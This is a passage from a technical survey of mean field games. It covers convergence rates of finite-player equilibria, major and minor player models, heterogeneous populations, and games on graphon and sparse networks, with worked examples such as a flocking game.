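The bracket is positive by assumption, so the gap in actions is small for any horizon that satisfies the condition. The errors on the right are multiplied by the gaps, so the mean square gap is of the order of the squared sampling error.

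For large N, the mean square gap between a player in the open-loop equilibrium and the copy, averaged over the players, is at most of the order of Fournier and Guillin's sampling estimate, which is N^(−1/2) for d below 4 and N^(−2/d) for d above 4. Here d is the dimension of both the state and the action. Although a state-action pair has 2d coordinates, the rate depends only on d because the equilibrium action is a Lipschitz function of the state. Laurière and Tangpi's rate depends on the sum of the state and action dimensions.

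Closed-loop equilibria converge at the same rate as open-loop ones. The squared gaps between the players' open-loop and closed-loop equilibrium paths, summed over all N players, are at most C/N, so a typical player's two paths differ by order 1/N. This agrees with the flocking game, where the two steering rates at time 0 differ by about 1/(4N). The proof bounds the derivatives of the N players' value functions by constants that don't depend on N, so it doesn't need the master equation. It assumes that the system of equations for these value functions has a sufficiently regular solution.

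Jackson and Mészáros also assume that the starting distribution has a finite moment of order greater than 4, that the costs have bounded second derivatives, and that moving the other players changes a player's cost at a bounded rate. The last assumption excludes the flocking game and the ore game in their original forms, because the cost of a player far from the average, or of a firm with very high output, can change arbitrarily fast as the others move. Djete's compactness theorems identify the possible limits without monotonicity, but according to Jackson and Mészáros, they require separability and give no convergence rate.

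### Choosing how much noise to bear

An investor who puts an amount a into shares has wealth that follows dX = a(θ dt + dB), where θ is the average return. The action now determines the size of the noise as well as the drift. If holding shares costs ½a² per unit of time, the best action is

a = −(θy + z),

where z is the process that appeared in Carmona and Delarue's backward equation as the coefficient of the noise. Previously z had no effect on the best action. Now players need to know it, and it can be much less regular than y. Standard estimates bound the integral of z² over time but not its size at any particular time. The distribution of actions may therefore jump from moment to moment, which defeats the fixed point argument of Carmona and Delarue, since it searches among flows that vary continuously in time.

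Carmona and Lacker's method of reweighting a fixed set of paths also fails, because one can measure the size of the noise from any stretch of a path. The set of paths with noise of size 1 therefore has no paths in common with the set with noise of size 1.1, and no weights can turn one set into the other.

Jackson and Tangpi used displacement monotonicity to obtain convergence rates over any horizon for games with controlled noise and common noise. Bayraktar and Horikawa (2026), in *Quantitative convergence rates for extended mean field games with volatility control*, call this a major advance, but it covers only interactions through states. They extend it to games in which players also respond to one another's actions and control the size of both their private noise and their exposure to the common noise. They prove that the MFE is unique and that the finite equilibria converge to it. The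 mean square gaps in states and actions, averaged over the players, are at most C/N. The theorem makes four main assumptions.

- The drift, the noise coefficients and the marginal costs are Lipschitz, and separability holds.
- The Hamiltonian, which now includes the noise coefficients multiplied by z, is strongly convex in the action and convex in the state. The terminal cost is convex in the state.
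- A monotonicity condition holds. When the noise differs between player and copy, the product ΔX · ΔY from step 2 above gains a further term, the product of the gap in noise coefficients and the gap in z. Bayraktar and Horikawa require that the rate of change, with this term included, be at most −C E|ΔX|², and that E[ΔG_x · ΔX] be at least C E|ΔX|², for some positive C.
- The coefficients of the forward–backward system have two bounded, Lipschitz derivatives with respect to the distribution.

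The theorem assumes that the finite-player games have equilibria. The flocking game fails the monotonicity condition because moving all players by the same distance doesn't change the marginal costs. It satisfies the condition if we add a small quadratic cost for distance from a fixed point, both during the game and at the deadline.

Smoothness in the distribution makes the rate independent of dimension. Bayraktar and Horikawa would have preferred not to assume it and to use Fournier and Guillin's sampling estimate instead, but that estimate requires a bound on a moment of z higher than the second at each time, and they could not obtain one.

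The table gives the order of the mean square gap in each of the three theorems when the state and the action each have d coordinates. The brackets show the factor by which N must grow to halve the typical gap, which is the square root of the mean square gap.

| d | Short game, separable (Laurière and Tangpi) | Displacement monotone (Jackson and Mészáros) | Monotone, separable, smooth in the distribution (Bayraktar and Horikawa) |
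|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1/2) (16) | N^(−1/2) (16) | 1/N (4) |
| 6 | N^(−1/6) (4,096) | N^(−1/3) (64) | 1/N (4) |
| 10 | N^(−1/10) (about a million) | N^(−1/5) (1,024) | 1/N (4) |

### Players too large to ignore

All the proofs so far rely on each player having little influence on the crowd. A version of the flocking game in which everybody wants to finish near a leader, instead of near the average, shows the effect of one large player. The leader's position is a Brownian motion that starts at 0, and λ = T = σ = 1. A limit that replaces all positions by a fixed flow of distributions keeps only the leader's average position, which is 0, so the players steer toward 0. Each player then has an expected cost of about 0.85. A player who steers toward the leader's current position instead lowers this cost by 0.15, however many followers there are.

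The fix is to keep the large player in the limit. Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, do this for one major player and N minor players who jump among finitely many states. They were motivated by a model of cyberattacks in which the attacker is the major player and the computer owners are the minor players. The major player sees its own state and the distribution of the minor players' states, and each minor player sees both of these and its own state.

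As N grows, the distribution of minor players remains random because it responds to the major player's random jumps. A minor player still takes this distribution as given, but the major player accounts for its own effect on it by solving a control problem whose state includes the distribution. An equilibrium is a pair of feedback rules, one for the major player and one for the minor players, each of which is a best reply when everybody else follows the pair. In some earlier formulations, only the minor players were in equilibrium with one another, and the major player acted as a leader.

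Carmona and Wang show that if these rules are Lipschitz, they form an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. Neither the major player nor any minor player can gain more than C/√N by switching to another rule whose Lipschitz constant is below some fixed bound. The proof also assumes that the major player's action doesn't directly affect the minor players' jumps, and that players stop leaving a state once its share of the population falls below a threshold.

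### Players of different types

Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, divides the interchangeability of players into homogeneity (all players have the same dynamics and costs) and anonymity (only the distribution of the other players matters). A population of a few large groups, such as cars and lorries on the same roads, violates one or both. This causes little difficulty, because one can add the group to each player's state as a component that never changes. The limit is then an ordinary mean field game.

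If every player is different, one has to choose how to group them. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, start from a game with N arbitrary players who move among finitely many states in discrete time. They divide the players into K groups, give everyone in a group the same costs and transition probabilities, and find an equilibrium of the mean field game with K populations. Each player in the original game then uses the equilibrium rule for their group.

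Dividing the players into more groups reduces the error from differences within groups but increases the error from the groups' finite size. Suppose each player wants to choose an action close to a personal target and loses half the squared distance from it, and the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the players are split by target into K equal groups and everyone aims at the middle of their group, the average loss is 1/(24K²). If the error from finite group size were √(K/N), the total error would be smallest with 3 groups for 10,000 players and 8 for a million.

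Cont and Hu give explicit bounds for both errors and treat finding the best division as an optimisation problem. When N is very large, the error from differences within groups dominates, and the problem becomes K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data points into groups around K centres. They measure the error by the average gain from deviating over all players, so a player who fits badly into every group may be able to gain much more.

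### Networks

On a network, the crowd differs from player to player. If w_ij is the strength of the link between players i and j, player i responds to the weighted distribution that puts weight w_ij/N on each player j's state. The limit replaces the matrix of links with a graphon, a symmetric function W(u, v) that gives the link strength between players labelled u and v in the interval from 0 to 1. For example, two communities with strong links inside each and weak links between them could have W = 1 if u and v lie in the same half of the interval and W = 0.2 otherwise.

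When a continuum of players have independent noises, one cannot integrate the noise over the labels. Lacker and Agathe Soret avoid this problem with a label-state formulation. They consider one typical player whose state is the pair (U, X), where the label U is drawn uniformly at the start and never changes. The unknown is the joint distribution of label and state. Given this distribution, a player with label u responds to the others weighted by W(u, ·), so the network game becomes a mean field game with a larger state. Many earlier theorems still don't apply, because the label has no noise and W may jump, as in the example with two communities.

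An equilibrium is a feedback rule that depends on time, label and state. In a finite network of N players, player i receives the label i/N and uses the rule for that label. Lacker and Soret prove that this gives approximate equilibria on any sequence of networks that converges to the graphon in the cut norm. Roughly, the total strength of the links between any two groups of players, divided by N², must be close to the value given by the graphon. Players have different positions in the network, so they can gain different amounts by deviating, and how many players the guarantee covers depends on the regularity of the graphon and the costs.

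The networks have to be dense enough for the law of large numbers to hold in each player's neighbourhood. If the states are independent, the random error in player i's weighted crowd has a variance of order (1/N²) Σ_j w_ij². Suppose any two players are linked with probability p, and each link has strength 1/p so that the total influence on a player stays near 1. The variance is then about 1/(Np), where Np is the average number of neighbours. So p may tend to zero as long as the average number of neighbours grows without bound.

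One can sometimes analyse cooperative problems without taking a limit. Devey (2025), in *Approximately Optimal Distributed Controls for High-Dimensional Stochastic Systems with Pairwise Interaction*, studies N players who minimise a shared convex cost. Players interact in pairs through their actions, and the interaction can differ from pair to pair. The network doesn't need to approach a graphon. Restricting everyone to strategies that use only their own state raises the average cost per player by at most M/√N. But each pair's interaction has weight 1/N² in the shared cost, so here too no player has much effect on any other.

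### Sparse networks

On a sparse network, players have a bounded number of neighbours however large the population is. Consider the flocking game with λ = T = σ = 1, where everyone starts at 0 and wants to finish near the average of their own D neighbours. If everyone uses the mean field rule and steers toward 0, a player who sees their neighbours can reduce their cost by exactly 1/(16D) by deviating. This is the earlier formula with D in place of N − 1, so the reduction doesn't depend on the total number of players. On a ring, where everybody has two neighbours, it is 0.031, or 6.6% of the player's cost.

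In a random network where players have ten neighbours on average, about 1% have three or fewer. Players with only one neighbour can save 0.06, ten times as much as a player with ten.

The exact open-loop equilibrium on a very long ring also differs from the MFE. A player's final position has variance 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, compared with 0.5 in the MFE. The final positions of two neighbours have a correlation of 0.27, which shrinks by the same factor with each further step along the ring. Lacker and Soret solved this kind of game on highly symmetric networks and found that the MFE is the correct limit only if the number of neighbours grows. On the ring, the population's distribution still becomes predictable as N grows, because players who are far apart are almost independent. But each player responds only to two neighbours, whose average stays random.
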